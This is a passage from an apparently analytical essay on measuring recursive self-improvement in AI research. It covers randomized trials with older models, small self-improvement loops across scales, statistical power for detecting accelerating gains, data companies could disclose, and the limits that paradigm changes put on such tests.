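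An AI company could use the same idea by randomly assigning an older model to some research projects. Developers have refused to join trials that take AI away completely, but they might accept a model a few months old. The main difficulty is that the trial would need many projects. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that self-sustaining acceleration requires a 15% productivity gain per ECI point. If similar projects typically vary in length by a factor of two, a company comparing models one point apart would need about 390 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain.

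With models five points apart, the same gain per point would double productivity, and 16 projects in each group would be enough. The result would be an average over five points, so it could hide a recent rise. Researchers also share code, so projects without the newer model would get some of its benefits, which would make the measured gain too small.

### Small loops at several scales

Small loops need the fewest resources to produce many generations. *RSI-Forge* (2026) turns research papers into 120 environments where agents try to improve a method. Each of four models runs three successive sessions in every environment, and later sessions inherit the solutions, experiment logs and notes from earlier ones. The models' weights stay fixed, so any progress comes from accumulated work rather than a better model.

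Results at one size may not hold at another. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTMs in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs with 30 times as much compute. A self-improvement loop that tested ideas only at the smaller size would have greatly underestimated the transformer's advantage. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, an Epoch AI guest post, reports that the largest past algorithmic advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

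Researchers could run the same self-improvement loop on models of four or five sizes and check whether the gains fade more slowly as the models get bigger. Genewein and colleagues call for "recursive improvement scaling laws" like this, similar to those that predict a large model's performance from smaller ones. If gains fell by 20% per round at the smallest size, 15% at the next and 10% at the third, results from small models alone would be a poor guide to the frontier. But predicting from this trend that gains would grow each round at some larger size would still be a guess until someone tested it at that size.

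### How many generations it would take

Suppose the first gain is 10 points. If each later gain is 10% larger than the one before, the sixth is 16.1 points, and if each is 10% smaller, the sixth is 5.9. The two cases are harder to tell apart in practice because each measurement has an error and nobody knows the true first gain.

The simplest test plots the logarithm of each gain against the generation number and fits a straight line. The slope is ln 1.1 = 0.095 for a 10% rise and ln 0.9 = −0.105 for a 10% fall, so the two differ by 0.2. With N gains and an independent error of s in each, the standard error of the slope is

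s / √(N(N² − 1)/12)

The difference of 0.2 has to be at least 3.3 standard errors to keep the chance of choosing the wrong hypothesis below 5%, whichever hypothesis is true. The table gives the smallest number of gains that achieves this.

| Error in each gain | Gains needed | Time at six months each | Time at two months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 2 years | 8 months |
| 20% | 6 | 3 years | 1 year |
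| 30% | 7 | 3.5 years | 14 months |
| 50% | 10 | 5 years | 20 months |

Distinguishing a 10% rise in gains from constant gains is harder, and requires nine measurements of the gain when each has a 20% error. If progress accelerates and generations get shorter, the evidence arrives faster, but there is less time to act on it.

Actual errors may be larger than any in the table. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon spans about 3.6 doublings, nearly three times the estimated gain over its predecessor. Results can also vary widely between runs of the same experiment. AIDE² made seven improvements in its main run, but only two and four when Srikanth and colleagues ran it twice more.

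Averaging over repeated runs reduces the error. Four runs per generation would cut a 20% error to 10% and the number of gains needed from six to four, but would quadruple the cost of each generation. With 120 independent chains, as in *RSI-Forge*, even a 50% error in each chain would shrink to about 5% in the average, and three rounds would be enough. A company has only one chain of frontier models, so it can't reduce random error in the same way.

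### What companies would have to publish

Cunningham and colleagues list data they want companies to release, and consider three items most important: how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies; how research spending divides between people, data, experiments and running AI researchers; and how much AI contributes directly, such as its share of technical advances. The table matches their requests and related proposals to the four series.

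| Series | Figures that would measure it | What is already public |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per generation | Training compute for each model since 2024, including later training stages, and efficiency at several scales | Benchmark scores, but little about compute |
| Generation time | Dates when each model entered use in research | Mainly release dates |
| Effort per gain | Spending on staff, experiments and internal inference, with a price index | Code per engineer, staff surveys and some growth rates for inference |
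| Carry-over | Share of advances that came from AI and reached the next model | Anthropic's estimate of how much research Claude leads |

The price index matters because chips get cheaper while wages don't fall. If research spending triples while prices fall by 20%, the company gets 3.75 times as much research. If efficiency also triples, r is 0.83, but ignoring the fall in prices would give 1.0. No standard index covers this mix of goods, so Cunningham and colleagues ask each company to build its own.

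How a company divides its research spending can substitute for an experiment. If the company spends efficiently, each input's share of spending equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input. But this assumes that managers already know how useful AI researchers are, which is part of what the data are meant to measure.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics. Several concern human oversight of AI research. Others bear directly on acceleration, including compute efficiency, headcount, compute use, compute's share of spending, and trials that compare people, AI and mixed teams. They think companies could report headcount, compute use and spending shares fairly easily. The trials would cost more, because companies would have to recruit skilled people and set the same tasks for every group.

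Each of these figures is ambiguous. Chan and colleagues point out that reaching 50% on a benchmark could get cheaper every year while the best achievable score stayed at 75%. Efficiency would then grow exponentially while maximum capability stayed the same. Headcount could stay high or rise until shortly before full automation, because people become more valuable while they are still the bottleneck. The share of spending that goes to compute rises when AI replaces staff, but also when a company buys more chips.

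Companies already publish more than they used to. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic has reported on contributor productivity, AI's role in development, oversight of AI agents, and the resources they use. OpenAI has reported productivity, the speed of experiments, the use of coding agents, and how often agents succeed or need help on tasks of different lengths.

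Secrecy is the main obstacle to getting the remaining measurements. Chan and colleagues suggest giving sensitive figures only to auditors or governments, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would hide each company's generation time, but they could still reveal the loop between companies in Burtsev's model.

### What a finite record can settle

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the equation behind the growth. Whether capability would reach infinity depends on the whole future relationship between capability and its rate of growth. A loop could be above the threshold for ten generations and then fall below it for good, or do the reverse, and even perfect data from those ten generations would not show that the change was coming.

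Noise causes the same problem in practice. Suppose six successive gains, each measured with a 20% error, appear to rise by 10% per generation. The 95% interval for that rise is about 0% to 21%. If the trend continued for another ten generations, gains could be anywhere from almost unchanged to 6.6 times as large.

Ord still accepts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against it. He would also want to know how the elasticity is changing and how far generation time could fall. He therefore suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

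Whether progress is accelerating now is a much easier question, because it concerns generations that already exist. Enough data on inputs could answer it to within a stated error. The distance to a known bottleneck is also measurable. Suppose a generation takes 20 weeks, including eight for a training run that nobody can shorten without more chips. Even if AI made everything else instantaneous, generations could arrive at most 2.5 times as often. Any further acceleration would have to come from larger gains per generation or a training run that needs less compute.

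Measurements like these could settle some of the forecasters' disagreements. If AI took over the research at a company with a nearly fixed stock of chips, a few generations could show whether progress slowed for lack of compute, as Davidson worries it might, or kept accelerating, as Lifland and colleagues expect. The measurements could not test Thorstad's doubts about growth over many orders of magnitude, because the generations needed to test them would not exist yet.

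### When the paradigm changes

All these tests work best while the basic way of building AI stays the same. A new architecture or training method might suddenly double gains that had shrunk for five generations and reduce the effort needed for each gain. An earlier result showing that gains were fading would then be accurate for the old paradigm but wrong as a forecast.

It is just as likely that researchers would make the opposite error and see stronger feedback in a jump in gains that came from a new method people discovered without much help from AI. Recording who found each major advance would help, as would giving the new method to a frozen older model. If the older model did nearly as well with it as the newer one, most of the jump came from the method. The comparison could still be unfair if the method suited only newer models.

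Generation time might get longer at first while engineers learned the new method, even if it later became much shorter. Carry-over could fall sharply because years of improvements to the old architecture would no longer apply. In the fixed-budget experiments, every builder would be working on an obsolete starting model. Small loops would have a similar problem, since an agent that can only edit an existing training script is unlikely to replace the whole approach.

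Researchers could reduce the confusion by deciding in advance what counts as a new paradigm and running the old tests alongside new ones. They could then fit separate trends before and after each paradigm change. That would show how self-improvement behaves within a paradigm, but not how often new paradigms arrive. If one arrived every five years, measuring six intervals would take 30 years.
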